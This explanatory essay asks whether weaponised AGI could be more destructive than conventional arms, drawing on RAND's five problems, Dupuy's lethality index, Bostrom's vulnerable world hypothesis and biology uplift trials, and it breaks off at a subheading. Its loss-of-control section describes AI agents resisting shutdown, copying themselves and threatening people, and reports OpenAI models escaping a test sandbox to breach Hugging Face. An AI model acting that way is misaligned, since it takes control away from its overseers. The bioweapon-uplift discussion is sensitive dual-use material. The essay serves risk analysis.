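# Weaponised artificial general intelligence: could it be more destructive than conventional arms?

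## What does it mean to weaponise AGI?

Weaponising artificial general intelligence (AGI) means deliberately using it to cause or threaten large-scale harm, or to design, make or direct the means of doing so. A state, a group or a single person could do this. AGI is AI that can do most cognitive tasks, such as programming, scientific research or military planning, at least as well as capable humans. Superintelligence is AI that is far more capable than humans at nearly all of those tasks. Some strategists and AI researchers argue that a hostile user could do much more harm with either one than with conventional weapons.

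Conventional arms include guns, shells, bombs, missiles and most drones. Weapons of mass destruction are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, which defence writers often shorten to CBRN. Radiological weapons spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. The two categories differ in how the weapons physically cause harm rather than in how many people they kill. AGI is software, so it belongs to neither category.

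The best AI systems of late 2026 work at or above expert level in some fields. In November the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, open since 1859, which he had found with Claude, a model made by his employer, Anthropic; two independent groups certified the proof within a day, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). In September Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, had told reporters that he personally believed his company had reached AGI, perhaps with its new model GPT-6 Astra, as reported in Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). But in a post carried by NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026), Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, responded to talk of superintelligence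 by saying that cars still cannot fully drive themselves.

There is no agreed test to settle the dispute. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, also said in September that AGI had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) noted that neither he nor Brockman gave a definition or a threshold. In *On the Geopolitics of AGI*, Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of RAND, a nonprofit research organisation that advises the US government, call the threshold "unknown, potentially unknowable".

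In assessing weapons, what a system can do matters more than whether it is called AGI. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* raises the possibility that the ability behind the Riemann proof does not carry over far beyond mathematics and coding. If so, a system might be very good at breaking into computer networks, which is largely a matter of code, but mediocre at running a biology laboratory.

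### Designer, operator, labour force

Model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model, are harmless until someone runs them. Anyone with a copy and enough chips can do so, and the harm depends on what they set the model to do. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, compares advanced AI with general-purpose inventions such as the marine chronometer, which was built for commercial navigation. Once navies could fix their longitude precisely, countries that had been safe from European fleets no longer were. The paper covers systems that plan, reason and coordinate. It leaves aside narrow software, such as the image recognition that steers a weapon just before it hits, but notes that the boundary is blurring. A missile with target-recognition software is still a conventional weapon, whereas AGI could do harm in broader ways, as a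 designer, an operator and a labour force.

As a designer, AGI would help people invent or make weapons, or the technology that weapons depend on. Pruet and colleagues suppose that by 2030 AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times faster than before, so that ten years of work yield a century of progress. By 2040, navies might be able to find nuclear missile submarines, whose value as a deterrent depends on being hard to detect. The last of the twelve Columbia-class submarines that the United States plans to build would not have made its first deployment by then. The assumed tenfold rate would be difficult to reach because people would still have to build the sensors and test them at sea, and faster thinking does little to shorten sea trials.

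As an operator, AGI would plan and carry out attacks. Cyberattacks are the natural example because they don't require a body. GPT-6 Astra is the first model OpenAI has rated "critical" for cybersecurity under its own safety framework. According to Axios, this means the model can potentially find and exploit unknown flaws across well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI limits the most powerful of these capabilities to a small group of trusted testers.

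As a labour force, AGI would do the work of the technicians, analysts and staff officers on whom a large military effort depends. This is possible because a trained model can be copied. Training takes tens of thousands of specialised chips, and the model's owner can then use chips like these to run many copies at once. In *Implications of Artificial General Intelligence on National and International Security*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio puts these copies at the equivalent of hundreds of thousands of automated workers. In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, Mitre (2025) asked US senators to imagine an AI laboratory with the equivalent of a million programmers available on demand, each as good as the top 1 per cent of humans.

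Nobody has shown anything on that scale, but there is a civilian forerunner. Business Today's *Anthropic's Claude AI takes on 167 year old maths mystery*, citing The Guardian, reports that OpenAI used 10,000 AI systems and $15 million, or about $1,500 per system, in a September attempt on another famous mathematical problem. Mathematics needs no equipment, but to run a factory or a weapons laboratory, the copies would also need robots or willing people.

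The limits on AGI would depend on its role. A weapon it designed would do no harm until somebody built it, and an attacking system would face defenders, who may have AI of their own. A workforce of copies could grow only as far as its owner's supply of chips and electricity allowed. But one system could fill all three roles in the same campaign, for instance by writing malicious software and then managing thousands of break-ins with it.

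### Misuse and loss of control

All these examples assume that the AI does what its operators want. They are cases of misuse, in which people choose the harm and the system helps them cause it. Samuel Martin's *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse* limits the term to catastrophes caused mainly by human decisions, and excludes those in which an AI works directly against its operators' decisions. An AI that obeys its operators could therefore take part in a war of extinction without malfunctioning.

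In a loss of control, a system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot stop or correct it. Bengio explains how this might happen without anyone intending it. An AI agent with almost any long-term goal is more likely to achieve it if it keeps running, so it has a reason to avoid being switched off. It might copy itself to many computers across the internet, or use persuasion and threats to influence the people who could shut it down. A limited real example occurred in July 2026, when some of OpenAI's models escaped from a sandbox (an isolated computing environment) during testing and breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The loss of control was temporary, as OpenAI remained in charge of its models and released GPT-6 Astra in September.

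Misuse can also turn into loss of control. Bengio points out that some groups want superintelligence to replace humanity as the dominant power, and a member of such a group could deliberately give a system the goal of preserving itself. A government rushing to field AI before a rival might produce the same result through carelessness.

The remedies still differ. Protecting model weights from theft does not help if the lawful owner cannot control the system, and perfecting control would make the system a more reliable tool for anyone who wanted to do harm with it.

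Much also depends on who the user is. A state may already have an army, weapons laboratories and nuclear warheads, and would look to AGI for speed, scale or an edge over rivals. A terrorist cell has none of these, and would look to AGI for skills that now take years of training. Martin likewise describes wars made worse by new weapons and automated command in the case of states, and AI-run research that lets terrorist groups, or even individuals, develop superweapons quickly and in secret. He rates war as high in severity and moderate in plausibility, but says his scores come from initial intuition, so they are little more than a guide to where he would look first. He also warns that protection against one user can strengthen another, because surveillance wide enough to catch a lone bomb-maker would give a government new means of controlling its citizens.

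### RAND's five problems

Mitre and Predd sorted the dangers into five problems in a RAND paper of February 2025, and Mitre presented the list to a Senate subcommittee the next month. They did not predict when or whether AGI would arrive, and argued only that the consequences would be serious enough to plan for. Their definition of AGI covers both human-level and superhuman ability, so some of the dangers they describe might require superintelligence rather than a system that only matches a good human professional.

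They call the first problem "wonder weapons". A wonder weapon would appear suddenly and give its first owner a decisive lead. Mitre's example is a "splendid" first cyber strike, which would leave the enemy unable to strike back in cyberspace. To work, the weapon must both arrive before rivals can counter it and succeed almost completely, because a half-successful strike would leave an angry opponent able to retaliate.

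The next problem, "systemic shifts", would develop more slowly. As many armed forces adopted AGI, it could change the balance between forces that hide and forces that search, between a few precise weapons and masses of cheap ones, or between central and dispersed command. Mitre draws on the history of military innovation to suggest that adopting a technology well matters more than inventing it. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, made much the same point to Pruet and colleagues when he compared an unprepared military to a person at a feast with their jaw wired shut. If adoption takes years and decides the outcome, a laboratory's early lead is worth less, and there is less reason to fear wonder weapons.

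"Empowered nonexperts" are untrained people whom AGI would teach to make dangerous weapons. Mitre describes the AGI as a "malicious mentor" that explains each step and puts it in context. He concedes that knowing how to build a weapon of mass destruction is different from building one, but argues that the practical barriers are falling too, partly because AI agents can carry out some tasks themselves. This risk should be measured by uplift, which is how much more a person can do with AI help than with other available tools, such as textbooks and search engines. An AI's answer about a pathogen provides no uplift if the same person could have found the information in a library.

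The fourth problem, "artificial entities", is that people could lose control of an AGI that acts in world affairs. Mitre imagines an AGI with advanced programming skills that escapes its confinement, operates across cyberspace and resists being shut down.

The last of the five dangers, "instability", is the only one that could arise without anyone building AGI. States and companies racing for AGI might cause the conflict they hoped to deter, and Mitre argues that what governments believe about AGI could matter as much as what it can do. A leader convinced that a rival was months away from a decisive capability might attack first, even if the capability would never have worked.

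These problems affect destructiveness in different ways. Wonder weapons and empowered nonexperts involve new means of doing harm, or new people able to do it. Systemic shifts would change who wins a war, though not necessarily how bloody it is, and instability would change how likely a war is. Artificial entities are not strictly a case of weaponisation, unless they escape human control because of a rush to build weapons.

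Efforts to solve one problem can also make another worse. Mitre said in an interview with RAND that an American AGI programme modelled on the Manhattan Project would make sense for keeping the United States in the lead, but might push China into a race. A moratorium would address the danger of a rogue AI, but risk another country going ahead and weaponising the technology. RAND followed the list with *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of views from inside and outside RAND, including a contribution from the political scientist James Fearon.

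### The strong claim and the modest claim

The strong form of the claim is that AGI would be exponentially more damaging than conventional arms, where "exponentially" loosely means many times. Martin comes close to this position when he lists "new WMDs more destructive than nuclear weapons" among the ways AI could worsen a total war. But he is describing a scenario, and he places several of the most exotic candidates (nanoweapons, orbital weapons and advanced nuclear arms) in the long term.

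Bengio holds a version of the strong claim about superintelligence, which he thinks could do harm on the scale of known existential risks. He cites a survey of nearly 3,000 published machine-learning researchers, in which between 37.8 and 51.4 per cent gave at least a 10 per cent chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. Those figures cover advanced AI in general, including loss of control, so they support a claim about weapons only indirectly. Respondents to the 2019 survey of researchers on which Martin draws also had low confidence in their own estimates, rating it at a median of 2 out of 7.

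According to Pruet and colleagues, the essays *Situational Awareness* and *AI 2027* argue that rapid AI progress could turn a small lead into a decisive advantage. In its full form, a decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for its holder to impose its will on every rival. The size of the advantage does not determine how much destruction it would involve. A state might gain one with very few deaths, if its rivals saw that resistance was hopeless and gave in, or it might trigger a desperate war on the way.

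The modest claim is that AGI, or AI somewhat short of it, could give more people access to weapons that cause mass casualties. Mitre treats this as a possibility worth planning for. Bengio goes further and says malicious actors could use advanced AI to facilitate mass destruction even before AGI emerges. Martin agrees on the near term and singles out biological weapons and cyberattacks because they rely heavily on software, can do great damage and have falling barriers to entry. None of this requires a new kind of weapon. Dangerous pathogens and nerve agents already exist, but few people can make them. Any single attack might be no worse than one a skilled team could mount today, but more people could carry one out, so the chance that one of them tried would rise.

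Researchers can test the modest claim now by giving one group of volunteers AI systems and another group ordinary tools, then comparing what each group manages to do. The strong claim concerns machines and weapons that mostly do not exist, so the case for it has to rely on argument and comparison with past weapons.

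## How can the destructiveness of AGI be compared with that of conventional arms?

How AGI compares with conventional arms depends on what is measured. The most familiar measure is deaths per use, the number of people killed by one raid, bomb or outbreak. By this measure, conventional weapons can be very destructive. On the night of 9–10 March 1945, about 300 American bombers set Tokyo on fire, and estimates of the dead range from roughly 80,000 to more than 100,000. The single atomic bomb dropped on Hiroshima had killed between about 70,000 and 140,000 people by the end of that year, a range that overlaps with the estimates for Tokyo.

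Disease has killed far more people than either attack. Estimates of deaths from the 1918 influenza range from about 17 million to 100 million, and writers most often quote 50 million. Governments have reported about 7 million deaths from COVID-19, while the World Health Organization estimated nearly 15 million excess deaths (deaths above the number expected in normal years) for 2020 and 2021 alone. Neither pandemic was an attack, so these figures show how deadly contagion can be but not how many people an attacker could kill with it.

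Counting deaths misses other kinds of harm. A cyberattack, for example, might close a port for a month without killing anyone. Bellamy and Zajtchuk, two military doctors, assess a weapon's lethality separately from its ability to cause casualties, because a weapon that mostly wounds can still cripple an army. *The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) defines AI weaponisation broadly enough to include digital harm, such as disabled infrastructure, and psychological harm, such as targeted propaganda.

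Cost per death shows what an attacker can afford, and the number of capable actors shows how many people or states could attack. Both measures can rank weapons in the opposite order from deaths per use. Millions of people can fire a rifle, but in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom counted only nine states with nuclear weapons and knew of no other group believed to have possessed one.

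Speed matters because a fast attack leaves little time to respond. A missile arrives in minutes, whereas a pandemic takes months to spread around the world, which gives governments time to close borders and develop vaccines. Geographic reach also differs. An artillery shell lands within a few dozen kilometres of the gun, but a pathogen or a self-spreading computer program can cross borders and spread back to the attacker's own country. That risk might deter a government, but not someone who wants to destroy everything.

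The last yardstick is reversibility. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) distinguish recoverable catastrophes from human extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent loss of human control over the future. They argue that evidence for severe disruption does not establish any of these permanent outcomes without an explanation of why rescue, adaptation and rebuilding would all fail. Tokyo and Hiroshima were both rebuilt after the bombings of 1945 and are large cities today.

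There is no agreed way to combine these measures into one number. US export controls have used the computing power needed to train a model as a guide to its danger, but this can mislead. Gupta and Reddie point out that Ukrainian forces use models that run on modest hardware and are about a thousand times smaller than the smallest large language models (the kind behind chatbots).

### Dupuy's lethality index

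The classic attempt to rank weapons on a single scale is the Theoretical Lethality Index of Trevor Dupuy, a US Army colonel turned military historian. He set it out in an annex to the Historical Evaluation and Research Organization's *Historical Trends Related to Weapon Lethality* (1964), a study for the US Army. The index estimates how many people a weapon could put out of action in an hour under ideal conditions. For most weapons, Dupuy multiplied six factors:

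Index = strikes per hour × targets per strike × share of hits that incapacitate × range factor × accuracy × reliability

The range factor is 1 + √(range in yards ÷ 1,000), so it rises more slowly as range increases. A sword has no range, so its factor is 1, and Dupuy gave it perfect accuracy and reliability. He assumed 100 blows an hour, each at one enemy, with one blow in five incapacitating, which gave a score of 100 × 0.2 = 20. For the 1903 Springfield rifle he assumed 600 shots an hour, a range of 800 yards and a much higher share of incapacitating hits, which gave 600 × 0.8 × 1.894 × 0.9 × 0.95, or about 778.

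For explosives, Dupuy imagined one soldier standing on every four square feet of the blast area. For tanks and aircraft, he added up the scores of the weapons on board, multiplied the total by the square root of the vehicle's speed in miles per hour, and added an allowance for its ability to survive hits.

| Weapon | Dupuy's index | Compared with a sword |
|---|---|---|
| Sword or pike | 20 | 1 |
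| Longbow | 34 | 1.7 times |
| Springfield rifle, 1903 | 778 | 39 times |
| First World War machine gun | 12,730 | 640 times |
| 105mm howitzer | 644,000 | 32,000 times |
| Second World War fighter-bomber | 3,037,900 | 152,000 times |
| 20-kiloton nuclear airburst | 48,550,000 | 2.4 million times |
| One-megaton nuclear airburst | 661,500,000 | 33 million times |

The megaton bomb releases 50 times as much energy as the 20-kiloton bomb but scores only about 14 times as high, because the area a blast destroys grows more slowly than its energy. These scores leave out heat, radiation and the aircraft or missile that delivers the bomb.

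The index ranks weapons but does not predict deaths. The 20-kiloton bomb scores 48.55 million because its blast would cover that many imaginary soldiers in close formation. The Hiroshima bomb was only slightly smaller, at about 15 kilotons, and killed several hundred times fewer people than that. Dupuy also admitted choosing some inputs arbitrarily, including the constant in the range formula.

Soldiers on real battlefields adapt to deadlier weapons. By Dupuy's figures, the weapons of a 100,000-man force had a combined score about 230 times higher in the Second World War than in the Napoleonic Wars, but the area the force occupied had also grown more than 200 times, from about 8 square miles to 1,727. Lawrence, in *Dispersion versus Lethality*, says that daily casualty rates fell even as weapons became deadlier, because troops dispersed, fought at longer range and made better use of cover.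 Dupuy, in a passage quoted by the Dupuy Institute, noted that loss rates in the 1973 Arab-Israeli War were similar to those in intensive battles of the Second World War and lower than those of the First.

Civilians have fewer ways to adapt than soldiers do. They can stay at home during a pandemic, but the residents of a city cannot spread out over 200 times the area. The history of falling casualty rates is therefore more reassuring about AI on the battlefield than about an attack on a population.

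A deadlier weapon does not guarantee victory either. In its main report, the Historical Evaluation and Research Organization concluded that no weapon except the atomic bomb had changed the balance of power simply by being invented. Other weapons did so only after armies found new ways to fight with them, and 15 to 20 years usually passed between a weapon's invention and its adoption. Mitre argues the same about AGI.

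Dupuy's formula cannot score AGI because software has no range, rate of fire or blast area. If AGI aimed a gun, the formula would score the gun, and better aim would raise that score only slightly. Dupuy gave the 105mm howitzer an accuracy of 0.9 and a reliability of 0.95, so raising both to a perfect 1 would add 17 per cent to its score. If AGI designed a bomb, the formula would score only the bomb. A program that attacked a power station would have no score, since the number of deaths would depend on matters such as whether hospitals had working generators.

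The index also does not account for price. In the blog post *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2018), the economist Robin Hanson quotes the futures researcher Anders Sandberg, who found that an AK-47 rifle and a nuclear weapon score about the same per dollar. Sandberg added that heavier weapons need large support teams. A reader objected that someone who steals a weapon does not pay what it cost to build. Similarly, someone who stole model weights would not have paid to train the model.

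### Expected deaths

Another way to compare dangers is to estimate the average number of deaths per year, taking into account how many people could attack and how often they would succeed:

Expected yearly deaths = capable actors × chance that each attempts an attack in a year × chance of success × deaths per success

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10 actors could each make a weapon that kills a million people. Each has a 1 per cent chance of attempting an attack in a given year, and one attempt in ten succeeds. Expected yearly deaths are 10 × 0.01 × 0.1 × 1,000,000 = 10,000.

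Now suppose AI makes the same weapon available to 10,000 actors. Most of the newcomers have no wish to use it, so the average chance of an attempt falls to 0.1 per cent. With the other terms unchanged, expected deaths are 10,000 × 0.001 × 0.1 × 1,000,000 = 1 million. Wider access has raised expected deaths a hundredfold, although the weapon is no more powerful.

The two worlds would feel very different to live in, which an average may not show. In the first, the chance of a successful attack in any year is about 1 per cent, so most people would live through decades without one and might conclude that the danger was imaginary. In the second, there would be one successful attack a year on average. If the actors decide independently, the chance of at least one in a given year is about 63 per cent.

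If the original 10 actors had a weapon that killed 100 million people, the result would be the same average of 1 million deaths a year. But it would require different precautions, because governments could watch or deter 10 actors individually much more easily than 10,000.

The calculation depends on inputs whose true values nobody knows. Attempts may also influence one another, since one successful attack could inspire imitators or lead to a crackdown. If better vaccines or filters cut the chance of success from 10 per cent to 0.1 per cent, the second world would be no more dangerous than the first. Experiments that measure biological uplift can help estimate the number of capable actors and their chance of success, but not how many people want to kill a million others.

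### Would the harm grow exponentially?

In mathematics, a quantity grows exponentially if it increases by the same proportion in every period, for example by doubling each week. The amount added therefore keeps getting larger.

Most of the ways AGI could help an attacker would multiply the harm. If AGI tripled each of the four terms in the formula for expected deaths, the total would rise 81-fold (3 × 3 × 3 × 3). That increase would happen once, and further increases would need better AI, more people with access to it or weaker defences.

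Exponential growth needs something that produces more of itself, as an infectious disease does for a while. If every infected person infects two others, one case leads to 1,024 new cases in the tenth round of infection and more than a million in the twentieth. By the thirty-third round, the number of new cases would exceed the world's population, so the doubling must end before then. In practice it ends much sooner, because people become immune or avoid one another.

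A computer program that copies itself from machine to machine can spread exponentially until it has infected most of the vulnerable computers or their owners have fixed the flaw it exploits. Factories that build more factories could also multiply exponentially until they ran short of materials, energy or land. Copies of an AGI might multiply too, but each would need chips to run on.

The final damage from a self-spreading program depends heavily on how many computers it can infect. Infections from two programs might double at the same speed and look alike in early figures, but a program that attacks a rare piece of equipment could remain a nuisance, while one that attacks a system found in most offices could become a disaster. AGI could make such an attack worse by speeding up the doubling or by raising the limit on infections, for instance by finding a flaw that more computers share.

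According to Sandberg, scores on Dupuy's index rose faster than exponentially from one weapon to the next, up to the hydrogen bomb. The increase from the 1903 rifle to the megaton bomb was nearly 20 doublings in about half a century. But people had to invent each new weapon, and past inventions do not guarantee that another will follow at the same rate. Battlefield casualty rates also did not rise with the index.

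### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is the best-known argument that wider access to destructive technology could endanger civilisation. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial inventions and grey ones are mixed or moderately harmful. A black ball is a technology that destroys the civilisation that invents it, either always or unless people take extraordinary precautions. People cannot put a ball back once they have drawn it, because they cannot undo an invention.

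Bostrom hypothesises that if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, governments cannot reliably stop individuals from breaking the law, and there is no dependable way to solve global problems that affect countries' vital interests. People also have a wide range of motives, and a few, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

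One proposed threshold for devastation is the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global economic output that lasts over a decade. Today, 15 per cent would be about 1.2 billion people. Even by the highest common estimate, the 1918 influenza killed less than 6 per cent of the world's population at the time.

#### Easy nukes

Bostrom illustrates the idea with a thought experiment about the physicist Leo Szilard, who conceived of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. A real atomic bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to make. Bostrom imagines that a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass would have been enough to make one.

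In the story, Szilard tries to keep the discovery secret. To persuade other physicists not to publish, he has to explain why, which spreads the secret further. The US government might ban nuclear physics, but some of the dismissed researchers would work out the reason. Scientists abroad would make the discovery themselves. Governments could try to confiscate glass and batteries, but people would hide them. Extortionists, people seeking revenge and the merely curious would destroy many cities. In Bostrom's optimistic version, strict surveillance and harsh punishment eventually restore some order. In the pessimistic one, civil wars with nuclear weapons continue until nobody can build a bomb any longer.

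The more damage a single attack does, the fewer attackers it takes to destroy civilisation, so the weapon does not have to be as easy to make. Bostrom considers a bomb of a few kilotons that takes five semi-skilled people a year to build, and thinks most cities might survive. But if the same team could make a biological agent that killed billions from a single release, he thinks civilisation would probably end within a few years.

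Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual, which would be more than 8,000 people in a world of about 8 billion. He estimates that halving their number would cut the risk of civilisation being devastated by only 5 or 10 per cent. In the invented example above, halving the chance of an attempt would halve expected deaths. But the risk of devastation depends on how many attackers it would take to devastate civilisation, which could be one or many thousands. If this number is uncertain by three to six powers of ten, halving the number of willing attackers makes a difference only in a narrow range of cases.

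States could be dangerous even if weapons did not spread to individuals. Bostrom calls one such case "safe first strike", in which technology makes it possible to destroy an enemy's nuclear forces before they can retaliate. Each side might then attack for fear that the other would strike first. In this case the destructive power already exists, and the new technology gives states a reason to use it.

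#### Objections

Hanson questions whether individuals and small groups are becoming more dangerous. He says he has seen no data series showing such a trend for guns, bombs, poison, germs, aircraft, computer hacking or financial crashes. He quotes the technology writer Kevin Kelly, who claimed in 2012 that a person working alone could kill no more people than someone could 200 or 2,000 years earlier. Sandberg likewise reported no strong trend in the damage that small actors do.

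This is good evidence against a steady rise in danger, but weaker evidence against a sudden one. In the easy-nukes story, a chart of past attacks would have looked reassuring until Szilard's idea became known. However, someone could use the same argument to defend the hypothesis after almost any run of peaceful years. A fairer test is whether particular barriers, such as the scarcity of materials or skills, are falling now.

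A commenter in the Effective Altruism Forum's discussion of *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* also objected that the urn metaphor makes disaster seem inevitable, because anyone who keeps drawing must eventually find a black ball if there is one. The commenter accepted that Bostrom doesn't claim this. Bostrom considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He also recommends developing protective technologies before the dangerous ones, which would be impossible if every draw were random.

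Hanson's other objections concern the remedy. Bostrom imagines stopping every potential attacker by having everyone wear a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, while AI checks the recordings for suspicious behaviour. He acknowledges that stronger policing and global government have serious drawbacks but barely discusses them because he considers them well known. Hanson replies that there may be unfamiliar drawbacks too, and that extreme scenarios are a poor basis for policy. For every unlikely disaster that more government might prevent, someone could imagine another that it might cause, such as a permanent tyranny.

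## Would AGI let more people make biological or chemical weapons?

The political scientist James Fearon doubts that AGI would overturn the balance between nuclear powers. In his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, he guesses that its most worrying effects on security would be mass subversion through propaganda and the "democratization" of weapons of mass destruction. He argues that if people everywhere could design, build and release a deadly and highly infectious pathogen, more than one of the world's 8 billion people would try.

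Fearon worries slightly less about states, because the threat of retaliation and the risk of infecting their own people may hold them back.

### Six barriers

Attackers need scientific knowledge, a workable plan, materials and equipment, and the laboratory skill to turn these into a working agent. They must then produce enough of the agent and deliver it to their victims. Failure at any of these six stages usually ends the attempt.

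AI lowers some of the barriers more than others. A chatbot can explain a scientific paper or draft a schedule, but it cannot physically carry out laboratory work. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a group has an even chance of getting past each of five barriers and a 1 in 100 chance of getting past the sixth, laboratory skill. Its overall chance of success is 0.5⁵ × 0.01, or 1 in 3,200. If AI made knowledge and planning certain, that chance would rise fourfold, to 1 in 800. If AI only raised laboratory skill to an even chance, it would rise fiftyfold, to 1 in 64. Attacks would become much more likely if the hardest barrier fell, because it leaves the most room for improvement.

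The sum treats the barriers as independent, but a trained microbiologist gets past several at once, so a group might gain more from one such recruit than from any chatbot. In one of Martin's scenarios, though, AI also makes it easy to recruit technically skilled people for mass-casualty attacks.

Production and delivery are bigger obstacles for chemical weapons than for contagious diseases. A nerve agent harms only the people it reaches, so killing thousands takes a large quantity and an effective way of spreading it. Fearon suggests that these requirements may have held back terrorists, partly because large-scale work is easier to detect. A contagious pathogen multiplies in its victims, who carry it to others, so he sees a particular danger in AGI that makes it easy to invent agents that spread by themselves.

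Better molecule design might add little to the chemical threat. A drug-discovery program run in reverse generated 40,000 toxic molecules in six hours, according to MIT Technology Review's *AIが生物兵器を生む日* ("The day AI gives rise to bioweapons"). The molecules existed only on a computer. Chemists have known since the 1930s how deadly nerve agents are, and a longer list of poisons does not help anyone make or spread them.

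### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday cult led by Shoko Asahara, tried harder than any other private group to build biological and chemical weapons. In the early 1990s it had a lot of money and thousands of members, including people with postgraduate training in biology and chemistry.

The cult's biological programme failed. Between 1990 and 1993, members sprayed what they hoped were botulinum toxin and anthrax in and around Tokyo. Nobody appears to have fallen ill. The anthrax was a harmless strain used in animal vaccines.

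Aum's chemists got further. They made the nerve agent sarin, which cult members used to kill eight people in Matsumoto in June 1994. On 20 March 1995 they released it on the Tokyo subway, killing 14 people, including a woman who died of her injuries 25 years later. Thousands more went to hospital. But the sarin was impure and the method of release was crude. The cult had also built a plant, reportedly for about $30 million, to make sarin by the tonne, but never got it working properly.

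Conventional explosives have killed more people in similar places. In 2004, terrorists killed more than 190 people by bombing commuter trains in Madrid, without using a laboratory or a chemical plant.

Money and trained staff were not enough for Aum, but it is only one case, and the cult had its own problems. Asahara valued loyalty over competence, and members prepared the subway attack in a hurry because they expected a police raid. A knowledgeable adviser might have caught some of their scientific mistakes. A similar group with a good AI system might avoid those mistakes and still be badly run.

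### Tacit knowledge

Biologists often explain failures like Aum's by a lack of tacit knowledge, which is skill that people learn by doing and find hard to write down. A cook may follow a recipe exactly and still ruin a sauce because the recipe cannot fully convey what the sauce should look like. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) describes three overlapping kinds: physical skill, such as steady hands; expert judgement, which people could write down but seldom do; and knowledge divided among the members of a team.

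Jia and her co-authors, who work at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, think people rely too heavily on this barrier. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision, or in weeks without it. Diagnosing a failure that no manual describes takes years of experience. But they argue that the simplest routes to misuse require only basic skills, which hundreds of thousands of people already have. American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022 alone.

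If they are right, biological attacks may be rare more because few people want to carry them out than because few people could. Aum fits this view poorly, because it had both the will and people with scientific training. It may have lacked judgement and teamwork, which Jia and colleagues agree are harder to acquire than bench skills.

### Tests on computers

By early 2025, AI models were outscoring biologists on written tests. OpenAI's o3 did better than 94 per cent of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. However, a novice might not know what to ask such a model, or notice when its answer was wrong.

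In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) compared novices given AI with novices limited to the internet on eight sets of computer-based tasks relevant to biosecurity. The novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate (95 per cent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four sets for which expert scores were available. The AI models often did better alone than with a novice, so the novices were not making full use of them.

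A multiple can look impressive when the starting point is low. The blog post *Novice Uplift?* puts accuracy at about 5 per cent without AI and 17 per cent with it. The ratio of those rounded figures is 3.4, so Zhang and colleagues probably calculated their multiple differently. Even with AI, a novice who answered wrongly five times out of six would struggle with a long procedure in which every step had to work.

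AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks in many steps, depend less on their users. *ABC-Bench* (2026) reported that leading models matched or beat human experts at tasks that combined biology with programming. One OpenAI model also wrote and ran instructions for a laboratory robot, which joined pieces of DNA. This is a routine job, and somebody has to own and maintain the robot, but it shows how automation could reduce the need for manual laboratory skill.

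Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* reports no public evidence that an AI agent has started a biological weapons project on its own, bought materials for one or released a pathogen.

### The 2025 laboratory trial

The best evidence on novices in a real laboratory comes from a randomised trial that the research group Active Site ran in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. Earlier hands-on studies were much smaller or shorter. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) describe the trial in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. The 153 participants had little laboratory experience, and most were undergraduates. One group of 77 could use the internet and the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, while the other 76 could use only the internet.

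Participants worked without human help for 39 four-hour sessions. They attempted five tasks that together resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence, though the trial used a harmless virus from gene therapy. The models ran without the safety filters that developers add to block dangerous requests, so refusals were less likely to hide what they could do.

The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks. Four people with AI did so (5.2 per cent), compared with five without it (6.6 per cent). The difference could easily be due to chance, and two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead.

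AI seemed more useful for some individual tasks. In the AI group, 68.8 per cent of participants succeeded in growing human cells, compared with 55.3 per cent of the internet group, though the difference fell just short of statistical significance. The AI group also finished this task about six days earlier on average and usually got further through the procedures.

Hong and colleagues then pooled the results of all five tasks. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have slightly lowered the chance of success or more than doubled it. They put the probability of some benefit at about 85 per cent. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded, so it is weaker evidence than a test planned in advance.

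The low success rate also made the main comparison uninformative. The team had planned for 18.8 per cent of the internet group and 40.4 per cent of the AI group to complete the central tasks. With so few successes, a trial of this size had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* concludes that the result gives some confidence that there was no large effect.

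The trial does not fully support either side of the argument about tacit knowledge. More than half of the internet group learned to grow cells, which the researchers had expected to be hard without a teacher. But very few people in either group could complete the whole sequence. Both groups rated YouTube their most helpful resource, possibly because videos show technique better than text does.

#### Bad advice or clumsy hands?

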